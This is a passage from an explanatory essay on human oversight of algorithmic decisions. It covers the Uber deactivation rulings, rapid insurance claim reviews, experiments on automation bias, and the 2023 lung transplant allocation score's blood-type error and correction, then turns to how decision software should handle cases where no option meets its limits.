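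That gave the drivers a right to information about how the algorithm had reached its conclusions. The court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not complied. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

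A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint, made on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the case concerned temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

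Uber denies this and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine shows how much a company can lose by leaving people out of such decisions, but it helps little with the harder question of how much human involvement is enough, since the authority found none. The 2023 ruling is more useful on that question because Uber did have reviewers in that case, and the court looked at what they had done.

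### 1.2 seconds per claim

Some of the strongest evidence about reviewers in American health insurance is how long they took. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2023 that software at the insurer Cigna compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for a given diagnosis. The software passed mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

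That is about 100 hours of work. Speed alone does not prove that the rejections were wrong, because a doctor may need very little time to see that a claim is hopeless. But nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and a doctor who has not opened the file knows only the software's output. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that nobody went without care because of the reviews, which took place after treatment. Patients sued the company that year.

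STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. The company has said that the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. That may be formally true, but an employee with this target can disagree with the algorithm by only a few hours in a typical stay before the disagreement counts against her.

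Both accounts come from journalists, and the companies dispute them. If the accounts are right, the doctors and case managers had qualifications and formal authority but lacked time or the freedom to disagree.

### Can people do what the law asks?

All of these rules assume that a person with enough time, training and authority will catch a machine's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and found very little evidence for that assumption. Twenty of them restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" involvement. None required anyone to test, before a system went into use, whether people could oversee it.

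Green argues that people mostly cannot oversee automated advice effectively. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from scores that predict reoffending, but they tend to do so to detain people the tool would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A rule that simply encouraged more overrides would have helped the police, who trusted the tool too much, but worsened the decisions of the judges, who were overriding theirs in the wrong cases.

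Experiments since then mostly support him. The EDPS summarises one that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025). Some decided without a recommendation, while others saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, so an employer could not have relied on them to filter out a biased system's advice. They also put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out.

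Medical studies give clearer error rates because each case has a right answer. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right. They did much better than the least experienced when it was wrong, but still got only 46% of those cases right. The right and wrong suggestions were on different mammograms, so harder images could explain some of the gap, though hardly all of it.

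A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, accuracy on those cases fell by roughly 23 percentage points. The training evidently did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group to show how much it helped.

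### Deciding before the machine does

Training is the most common remedy, followed by explanation, but explanations can backfire. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, which seems to have made the wrong drug look more plausible.

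Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision before seeing an algorithm's suggestion helped people make better use of it. In one of them, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people replace ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI. Those who had to decide first, or had to ask or wait for the advice, followed wrong advice less often than those who got it straight away with an explanation. They also liked these arrangements least, which is a practical problem for any institution that lets its staff choose the software.

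Deciding before seeing the AI's advice does not fully prevent errors, because people can still change their minds afterwards. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases they gave up a sound estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

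Still, because the experts gave an answer before seeing the advice, it was possible to count how often they abandoned a good estimate. The city could treat the official who approves repair schedules like its reviewer, and have her write down her own choice before she sees the totals. A year later, someone could read her notes to see how often the totals changed her mind, and whether they should have.

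### How often should a reviewer disagree?

Many institutions watch the override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes. European guidance has suggested that if people nearly always agree with an algorithm, its decisions may count as solely automated. The EDPS suggests override frequency as one measure of performance. Green finds the idea almost backwards, because an institution should fix or stop using a system that needs many overrides.

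Some arithmetic supports both sides. For yes-or-no decisions, suppose that the software is right in a share $a$ of cases, and that the reviewer corrects a share $d$ of its mistakes but wrongly overturns a share $f$ of its correct outputs. Then

$$\text{accuracy after review} = a(1-f) + (1-a)d$$

If the software is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its mistakes and overturns 5% of its correct outputs overrides 10.5% of cases and raises accuracy to 91.5%. A reviewer who overrides the same share of cases at random lowers accuracy to about 82%. The override rate can therefore identify a reviewer who never disagrees, but it can't distinguish careful review from random overrides.

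The formula also shows that the reviewer's job gets harder as the software improves, because she helps only if $(1-a)d$ is larger than $af$. At 90% accuracy she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, and at 99%, more than 99 times. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983, noting that an institution installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it.

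Planted errors measure $d$ directly, as they did for the physicists who reviewed radiotherapy plans. The EDPS recommends introducing simulated anomalies regularly where this harms nobody. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping", in which the reviewer receives deliberately misleading information, and recommends logging the reasons for each override. To measure $f$, the institution needs to review a sample of overrides and find out how many were justified. Counting overrides takes much less work, which may explain why it is more common.

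### Who gets the blame?

Green's second criticism would apply even if reviewers were excellent. He argues that requiring human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts blame for it from the people who chose it to the person reviewing it.

Green's legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court knew that the tool's accuracy and fairness were in doubt, and responded by insisting that judges keep their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the doubts about it remain.

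His example of blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who called it "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

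Green proposes requiring agencies to publish a written justification before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to show that the use crosses no "red line" (he counts police facial recognition as one), that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who will do the job. It would continue to monitor the staff afterwards.

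Then the public or an elected body would have to approve. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers them.

He would leave a decision entirely to people when it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. When the algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little discretion, he would rely mostly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

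Some of the evidence supports reviewers more than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure of what a person adds. An assessor who spots the dentist's appointment prevents an absurd result that happens perhaps once in a thousand cases, and an experiment with six or 50 cases would almost never include one. Green could fairly reply that an agency relying on this benefit should show that its assessors do catch such errors.

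Another objection is that people may be owed a human decision even if it is no more accurate. Someone who loses her job can argue with a manager, and the manager has to look at her while he explains. This argument has some force, but it supports only reviews in which the person can be heard, so it doesn't justify having someone sign off a batch of claims at 1.2 seconds each.

Regulators have moved partly towards Green's position. The EDPS now says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into service until its makers have dealt with the risks. The British reform lets an organisation openly admit that a machine decides and offer an appeal instead. Green had already objected to relying on appeals, because people have to complain after they have been harmed, and many will not know that they can.

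His own remedy also depends on people reading documents carefully. The agency that wants the algorithm would write the justification, as Canadian departments do with their impact assessments, and councillors can approve a report without reading it as easily as a doctor can reject a claim that way. But a council would face only a handful of these votes a year, while Cigna's doctors faced thousands of claims a week. The council would also vote before any department depended on the software, when it is still easy to say no.

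## What can a gate verify, and what can it miss?

A council with time to read everything can still approve a mistake, as happened with the score that ranks Americans waiting for a lung transplant. A committee declared the weights, explained them in writing, had analysts simulate the results, asked the public for comments and got its board's approval. The simulation predicted that patients with type O blood would receive more transplants, but they received fewer in the first three months of the score's use.

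### How the score ranks patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for distributing donated organs in the United States under a federal contract. Until March 2023, its software offered lungs to one group of patients after another, starting with those near the donor. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* that a patient 248 nautical miles from the donor would get an offer before a higher-priority patient at 252.

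The composite allocation score replaced the groups with one number. The software first removes anyone who cannot accept the organ, such as a patient with an incompatible blood type. It then applies the same additive model that the city uses. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* explains that each remaining patient gets a rating from 0 to 100% on each attribute, and the one with the highest weighted total gets the first offer.

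| Attribute | Weight at launch | Who gets the most points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | Patients likely to die soon without a transplant |
| Post-transplant survival | 25 | Patients likely to live longest in the five years after one |
| Biology | 15 | Patients who can accept few donors, because of blood type (5), antibodies (5) or height (5) |
| Patient access | 25 | Children (20) and people who once donated an organ (5) |
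| Placement efficiency | 10 | Patients close to the donor hospital |

To choose the weights, the network asked people involved in transplantation to compare criteria in pairs, and ran several rounds of an exercise that infers weights from people's choices. This gave biology its 15 points. The committee wanted to see the consequences before setting the weights for urgency, later survival and efficiency. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a federal contractor that analyses transplant data, simulated six combinations of weights using data on patients from 2018 and 2019.

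In simulation, 435 patients died on the waiting list under the old rules and 260 under the combination the network adopted, which weighted urgency and survival after transplant equally. Giving urgency twice the weight cut deaths to 231, but equal weights sent more lungs to the patients likely to live longest with them.

In 2021, Miller's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* put the weights, rating scales and a monitoring plan out for public comment. The committee's briefing paper went to the Board that December, and the score took effect on 9 March 2023.

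### Five points that came to less than half a point

Patients with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors. Type A patients can also accept type A lungs, type B patients can also accept type B lungs, and type AB patients can accept any. In 2019, 1,375 of 2,751 lung donors had type O blood, so about half of all donors were unsuitable for a type O patient. The network turned the proportion of unsuitable donors, $p$, into a rating with a steep curve:

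$$\text{rating} = \frac{100^{\,p} - 1}{99}$$

For type O, $p$ is 0.5002 and $100^{p}$ is about 10, so the rating is 9.1%. Multiplying this by the weight of 5 gives 0.455 points.

The same curve also applied to antibodies and height, where it makes more sense. Some patients have antibodies against 99% of donors, and the curve gives them a rating of about 95%. No blood type rules out more than half of donors, so nobody could earn more than 0.455 of the five points for blood type. On the scale for post-transplant survival, one point is worth about 73 days of predicted life. The full five points would have offset a year, but 0.455 points offset only 33 days.

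The policy itself listed the 0.455, so none of this was secret. It was not necessarily a mistake either, because the committee had evidence that type O patients would do well anyway. If they did, a small bonus would have been enough.

### A simulation that ignored blood type

*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that the committee considered giving blood type more weight. It decided against this because the simulated transplant rate for type O patients rose under every combination, from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93, and a larger bonus looked unfair to other patients. The committee did add transplants by blood type to its monitoring plan.

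The simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The old rules had generally offered lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type. The new score dropped that priority, so type O patients had to compete with everyone for type O lungs. In the simulation they could make up the loss with type A and type B lungs, which they could not have received in reality.

The live software did not have this fault. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* confirms that the software screened out incompatible blood types correctly, so an auditor who tested it against the approved policy would have found nothing wrong. Peer review did not catch the error either. A journal published the simulation results in 2022 and issued a correction in 2024.

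The published figures contained one clue. The simulation gave type O patients between 51.1% and 51.4% of all transplants, although only 50% of the donors in the committee's 2019 figures had type O blood. Even if every type O lung had gone to a type O patient, those patients should have received only about half of the transplants. A small excess was possible, because the two figures do not cover exactly the same donors and one donor can supply single lungs to two patients, but it was very unlikely under rules that had just stopped reserving type O lungs for type O patients. This is easy to see in hindsight, but a reviewer would have had to think of comparing two numbers from different documents.

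### What monitoring found

The committee received its first monitoring report in July 2023, and most of the results were good. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* gives a 15.9% rise in lung transplants overall, but the figures for type O patients worsened.

| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients of all types who died or became too sick | 52 | 30 |
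| Transplants for type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Type O patients' share of transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

The fall from 308 to 276 could have been chance, since quarterly counts of that size often differ by about 25 at random. The fall in type O patients' share of transplants is much stronger evidence. By a rough calculation, it is about four times its margin of random error, and these patients still made up around half of the waiting list. Monitoring only total transplants and deaths would have indicated success.

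Type O patients were also sicker than others when they got a transplant, though not when they joined the list. The registry's staff looked into why the results differed from the prediction and found the error in the simulation.

The Board approved a correction on 22 September, after a two-week public comment period instead of the usual 45 days or more. It took effect on 27 September, 202 days after the launch.

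### Deriving the corrected points

The correction left the weight at 5 and changed the scale. The first step divides each blood type's proportion of unsuitable donors by the highest proportion, which is type O's:

$$x = \frac{p}{0.50018}$$

The second step applies a gentler curve, with a base of 25 instead of 100, and multiplies by the weight:

$$\text{points} = 5 \times \frac{25^{\,x} - 1}{24}$$

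| Blood type | $p$ | $x$ | $25^{x}$ | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.50018 | 1 | 25 | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 0.38277 | 0.76526 | 11.74 | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.13959 | 0.27907 | 2.46 | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Type O patients' points rose elevenfold without any change in the published weights. The first step accounted for most of the increase. With the gentler curve alone, these patients would have received only 0.834 points.

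The committee's leaders looked at 11 scales and advised against giving points only to patients with the donor's own blood type. The committee rejected two scales that copied patients' current urgency scores, because it would have had to keep adjusting the scales. A stretched scale with a straight line instead of a curve would have given type A and type B patients more points, but the estimated median distance between donor and patient would have been 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the chosen scale.

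This time the committee had two kinds of evidence. A team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran an older version of the simulation with the blood-type fault repaired. The registry took real lists of patients from March to July 2023, reordered them by each new scale, and assumed that the patient at the same position would accept the lungs. The second method cannot predict how surgeons will change their behaviour, but it could not have repeated the original error, because the live software had already removed incompatible patients from those lists.

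### Did the correction work?

The correction partly worked. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared adult patients in the six and a half months before the correction with those in the six and a half months after. Before it, type O patients received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of otherwise similar type A patients (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.45). Afterwards, type O patients received them at 0.52 times the rate of those same type A patients (0.45 to 0.59).

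They also estimated what would have happened if the network had used the corrected points from the start. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, nearly all of which would otherwise have gone to types A and B. Deaths would have fallen by 4.6 among type O patients and risen by 4.8 among types A and B, leaving the total at about 105. The method held the number of transplants constant but not the number of deaths, so it did not guarantee equal death totals. On this evidence, the correction does not seem to have saved lives overall, so the argument for it is that it was fairer.

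Tall patients had been getting transplants much faster than short ones. The correction also narrowed this gap, although nobody had changed the points for height, because increasing one item's weight in a weighted sum reduces the influence of all the others.

The comparison was not randomised, and the supply of type O donors rose in early 2024. Lyden and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the first four months of each period and got much the same result. They work for the registry whose simulation contained the error, and Valapour is an author of both papers. The estimate may still be right, but an independent evaluation would be more persuasive.

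Minutes from OPTN (2025) show that in the two years after the correction, patients of every blood type got transplants faster than before March 2023, but type O patients gained less than the others, so the gap between them was wider than under the old system. Simulations that raised the weight of blood type as high as 50% narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lyden and colleagues note that the score was never meant to produce equal rates, so whether the gap counts as a fault depends on what one thinks the five points were for.

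### How many transplants did type O patients lose?

The public learned of the error mainly through a dispute over how the network had disclosed it. In January 2024 the American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the network had mentioned the error in the middle of a monitoring report, where it was "hidden in plain sight", according to the Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024). The society asked for a count of the patients affected. The network had estimated about 35 missed transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team put the loss at 138.

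The choice of baseline could explain much of this difference. Type O patients received 32 fewer transplants in those three months than in the three before. But if they had kept their 45.8% share of a growing total, they would have received about 357, 81 more than they did. The second comparison seems fairer, since there was no medical reason for them to miss out on the general increase.

The network said that its monitoring had "worked as intended", which is true but incomplete. It refused to publish its analysis of how the error arose, arguing that staff speak more openly when such reviews are confidential. That is a good reason to withhold interviews but a weak one to withhold the technical findings, especially as the network was then preparing similar scores for kidneys, livers and hearts.

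### New weights in 2026

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, raised the further problem that more organs were going to patients out of order. The increase for lungs had coincided with the new score, and HRSA blamed the longer distances and more complicated lists. The concern was serious because the ranking does little good if coordinators skip the patients at the top.

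The lung committee met on 17 November to consider giving more weight to short distances. According to OPTN (2025), 12 members recommended no change for now because the practice was already declining. When asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on a change, nine chose to raise placement efficiency from 10 points to 15, with a steeper penalty beyond 400 nautical miles, and three abstained. Three days later, the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise placement efficiency to 15 points as an emergency action (OPTN, 2025).

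The change took effect in May 2026. Every other weight shrank in proportion, so blood type now counts for up to 4.7222 points. Type O patients get all of them, type B patients get 2.1138 and type A patients get 0.2864. Between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, each mile lowers a patient's score by 0.015 points, so about 315 extra miles in that range cancel a type O patient's advantage over a type AB patient.

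Clinicians and patients objected in the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, wrote that nobody had modelled the combined effect of the three changes to blood-type priority since 2023. He also argued that a change that took six months to implement was not an emergency. The second point is hard to answer, because the Board could have held a consultation in those months. RT, a respiratory care magazine, reports that modelling in an outside study suggests the change may displace nearly 24% of the highest-priority patients.

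The comment period closed on 3 July 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group that opposes the change. Under the Board's resolution, the new weights lapse 12 months after taking effect unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces them.

### What a gate can check

A reviewer with the documents and access to the software could have made at least six checks on the original score.

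| Check | Result for the 2023 score |
|---|---|
| Completeness: does the declaration include everything that affects the result? | Yes. The policy gave the weights and the points |
| Arithmetic: do the numbers follow from the formulas? | Yes. The weights add up to 100, and the curve does give 0.455 |
| Range: can a patient earn the points that the weight promises? | No. The most anyone could earn for blood type was 0.455 out of 5 |
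| Consistency: do the figures agree with one another? | Doubtful. Type O patients had a larger predicted share of transplants than type O donors could supply |
| Authority: did the right body approve it? | Yes. The Board did |
| Version: does the live software follow the approved policy? | On blood-type screening, yes |

Two of these checks should have prompted someone to ask questions. Either could have led them to check how the simulation matched donors to patients, though neither would have proved that anything was wrong. The checks also take little effort. For the city, the range check means asking whether any real schedule could score 0 or 100 on each criterion.

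A failed check does not always matter. The 2026 weights add up to 99.9999 because of rounding, and no patient will notice.

### What needs other safeguards

Even a score that passed all six checks could have the wrong weights. Whether longer lives after transplants justify 29 more deaths on the waiting list is a moral choice that the committee would have to make and take responsibility for. A trial run on past cases at least shows what the choice involves. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (October 2026) described such a test of a proposed heart score on the lists for 45,530 donor hearts. Without a transplant, 15.7% of the patients at the top of the list under the new score would die within six weeks, compared with 11.2% under the current system. The new score is therefore better at finding the sickest patients, but the test can't show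 that they should always come first.

The remedy for faulty evidence is independent replication. A second team should build its own simulation from the written rules, because a team that reruns the first team's code will reproduce its mistakes. If such a team had programmed the rule that type O patients accept only type O lungs, the two predictions would have differed before the launch. Replication costs money and delays a policy that may be doing good. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that deaths and removals for sickness fell by 29% in the score's first year, so a year's delay would also have harmed patients. A cheaper step is to list the simulation's assumptions in plain words. At the October 2025 meeting, an HRSA representative said the latest simulation assumed that everyone followed the list, and a presenter had to explain that its data already included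 organs given out of order.

A reviewer also cannot confirm that the stated purpose is the real one. The stated aims of the 2026 change are shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance. At the November meeting, an HRSA representative added that the network now faced legal liability, and said this was why the subject had dominated the previous six weeks. The two motives are compatible, since the liability came from breaking the rules that the change is supposed to help people follow. But a board worried about lawsuits may accept more medical risk than one worried only about patients. Published minutes help, because without them nobody outside the meeting would know about the concern over liability. An institution can also say in advance what result would show that the stated purpose had failed. That is difficult in this case because out-of-order allocation of organs was already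 falling before the weights changed, so a further fall would not show that the new weights had caused it.

Donors, patients and surgeons' habits also change after approval, and monitoring is the main protection against the effects. Monitoring revealed the blood-type error because the committee had decided before the launch to count transplants by blood type. It is much less useful for detecting rare harms. Lyden and colleagues counted 92 deaths or removals for sickness in the first of their two periods and 97 in the second. Chance alone can easily move such a count by ten, so five extra deaths caused by a policy would be undetectable. A registry representative gave the committee a similar warning in November 2025, and added that patients who wait longer may be much sicker when they reach a transplant. Waiting times and sickness at transplant are therefore better early signals than deaths.

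An expiry date protects against monitoring that nobody acts on, because the approval ends unless someone renews it. The Board's 12-month limit does this, but if a year is too short to detect extra deaths, the Board may renew the weights because it has seen no evidence of harm, even though it had little chance of seeing any. The renewal rule should therefore specify what evidence would justify keeping the setting. For the city's seven-day limit, the rule could require the engineers to show by 1 October that at least 95% of last winter's patches held for seven days. If they did not, the limit would lapse.

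## What happens when no option meets the declared requirements?

Suppose last winter's patches held and the city renews the seven-day limit, but the council cuts the budget for urgent repairs from £90,000 to £80,000. Schedule A costs £95,000 and C costs £85,000, so both are too expensive. B costs £70,000 but takes nine days. No schedule meets both limits, so there are none left to rank using the weights.

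What should happen next depends on why the software found nothing.

### Five reasons for an empty list

In the city, the limits do conflict, at least for these three schedules. A contractor might still offer a fourth schedule that costs £80,000 and takes seven days, so it is worth asking before giving up a limit.

A wrong parameter can also make every option fail. If an engineer types the budget as £8,000, all three schedules fail. One clue is that every option misses the same limit by a wide margin. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *NEM dispatch engine constraint calculation error* describes a similar case from August 2022 in the National Electricity Market, which covers the south and east of Australia. An IT change made the market's software calculate false requirements for the services that keep the grid's frequency steady. These requirements far exceeded what was available, and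 prices for the services rose to around the market's cap in every region until the operator reversed the change. Deciding which requirement to relax would have wasted time, because the requirements were wrong.

Missing data can also leave no option that meets the requirements. If the duration of schedule C is blank, software that reads a blank as zero will pass it and software that reads a blank as a failure will reject it, though neither has compared an actual duration with the seven-day limit. *Optimization of Survey Weights under a Large Number of Conflicting Constraints* (Williams and Savitsky, 2019) describes how statisticians weighted a 2014 US survey on drug use and health. They chose how many people each respondent should represent so that the survey's totals would match known population figures. For New England, they matched 196 of 267 possible figures. Four of the 267 concerned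 characteristics that nobody in the sample had, so no weights could have matched them.

Too little evidence can also leave no option that meets the requirements. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that software for reading invoices and bank statements should meet separate limits on critical errors, such as a wrong amount, and that a high overall score should not make up for missing one. The software passes only if the upper end of the plausible range for its error rate is within the limit. A program that read 100 amounts without a mistake could still, at 95% confidence, have a true error rate of nearly 3%, so it would fail a limit of 1%. Another 199 faultless readings might be enough for it to pass.

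Finally, the software may have run out of time. Forty streets can be repaired in about $8 \times 10^{47}$ different orders. A good program skips most of these, but may still reach its time limit before it finds an acceptable order or proves that none exists. The output should state whether the program proved that no acceptable order exists or ran out of time, because a program that finds none in ten minutes might find one in an hour.

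### Finding the limits that clash

A large system may have hundreds of limits, so telling an official only that some of them conflict doesn't help much. An irreducible infeasible subset is a set of limits that no option can meet together, but if any one of them is removed, at least one option can meet the others.

The deletion method finds such a set by removing the limits one at a time. If no option meets the remaining limits, the removed limit stays out because the conflict doesn't depend on it. If an option does meet them, the limit goes back in. The table shows this for the city, with a minimum safety score of 50 as a third limit.

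| Limit removed | Limits still in force | Schedules that qualify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score of at least 50 | Budget, deadline | None | Stays out |
| Budget of £80,000 | Deadline | A and C | Goes back |
| Deadline of seven days | Budget | B | Goes back |

That leaves the budget and the deadline. One pass is enough, because if an option appears when the budget limit is removed, it will still be there when other limits are also removed. But every step requires solving the whole problem again, which can be slow with thousands of limits.

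The method finds one conflict, and there may be others. Suppose the city also requires a disruption score of at least 65, which only B meets. The deadline now clashes with the budget and, separately, with the disruption limit. If the software happens to remove the disruption limit first, it will report only the clash between budget and deadline. The head of highways might then find another £5,000 and discover that she still has no schedule. The software therefore needs to run the method again after each fix. (Here the deadline is part of both conflicts, so dropping it would resolve them together.)

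The result also can't show which limit is at fault, because it would be the same whether someone mistyped the budget or the council really cut it.

### Who chooses which limit gives way?

If the city drops the budget limit, A and C qualify, and C wins by 61.5 to 53. If it drops the deadline instead, only B qualifies. The declared weights cover trade-offs between schedules within the limits, so they don't settle whether going £5,000 over budget is worse than finishing two days late. That is another value judgement, which the city can have someone make when the case arises or settle in advance.

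| Response | In the city | Who makes the judgement | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for a person | The case goes to the head of highways, and no work order goes out | She does, knowing the case | The roads stay broken while she decides |
| Relax by declared penalties | The software picks a schedule using signed rates for each kind of breach | Whoever signed the rates | The rates produce a result nobody intended |
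| Fall back to a default | Crews fill the most dangerous holes and leave the rest | Whoever chose the default | It may suit this case badly |
| Refuse | The software closes the case | Whoever set the limits | The need remains |

A hold makes most sense when a delay would do little harm, because it gives a person time to do things that the software can't. The head of highways could ask the finance department for £5,000 or ask the contractor to leave out a street. She has to know that the case is waiting for her, so a hold also needs a record and a deadline.

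A default has to be reasonably safe whatever the circumstances. For example, if a traffic light controller detects green lights in conflicting directions, it switches the junction to flashing signals, which are slow for everyone but much safer. The default needs approval in advance, like any other parameter, and somebody should check that the city can afford it.

Refusal suits cases where a bad answer is worse than none. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, built an AI system that answers questions about Bangladesh's labour law. It gives each legal claim in a draft answer a trust score and releases only claims above a threshold. The aim is that the expected rate of wrongly accepted claims should be at most 10%, so the threshold $\tau$ has to satisfy

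$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le 0.10$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims that people have already labelled right or wrong, and $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the rate of wrong acceptances among them at threshold $\tau$. If no threshold passes, the gate rejects every claim. With only eight labelled claims, the second term alone is 0.11, so the system would release nothing even if it had made no mistakes. In tests with enough data, the rate of wrong acceptances was 8.1%. The system also distinguishes answers whose claims all failed from those for which it produced no claims, which helps people find out what went wrong.

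### Letting penalties decide

A penalty turns a breach into a loss of points. Suppose the city subtracts 1 point for every £1,000 over budget and 10 points for every day late. The table also shows the result at 2 points a day.

| Schedule | Total before penalties | Breach | At 10 points a day | At 2 points a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | £15,000 over | 38 | 38 |
| B | 74 | 2 days late | 54 | 70 |
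| C | 61.5 | £5,000 over | 56.5 | 56.5 |

With a penalty of 10 points a day, C wins by 56.5 to 54. At 2 points a day, B wins by 70 to 56.5. The winner changes at 8.75 points, so anyone who can edit the penalty rate can choose the schedule. Penalty rates are declared parameters and, like the weights, need stated reasons, review and a signature.

On the city's cost scale, saving £1,000 adds 1.2 points to the total, so a penalty of 10 points per day of delay means the city would give up a saving of about £8,300 to avoid one day's delay. With a penalty of 2 points, it would give up about £1,700.

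A less obvious problem is that low penalties can make the software choose a schedule that breaks a limit even when another schedule meets them all. With the original budget of £90,000, C met both limits and scored 61.5. With a penalty of 2 points for each day late, B would have scored 70 and won despite missing the deadline. Any rate below 6.25 points a day would have had the same result. The simplest protection is to apply penalties only after the software has confirmed that no schedule qualifies.

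### An electricity market that cannot wait

The software that runs Australia's National Electricity Market must tell power stations every five minutes how much to generate, so the decision cannot be postponed. AEMO's *Constraint Relaxation Procedure* (2017) therefore treats failure to find a solution as unacceptable and specifies in advance which limits to relax.

Each kind of limit has a constraint violation penalty factor, which is a multiple of the market price cap, the highest price allowed in the market. The penalty for breaking a limit is

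$$\text{penalty per hour} = \text{factor} \times \text{price cap} \times \text{megawatts over the limit}$$

The penalty per megawatt is higher than the cap, with a few exceptions, so the software will use all the power on offer, however expensive, before it breaks a limit. This avoids the problem the city would have with 2 points a day.

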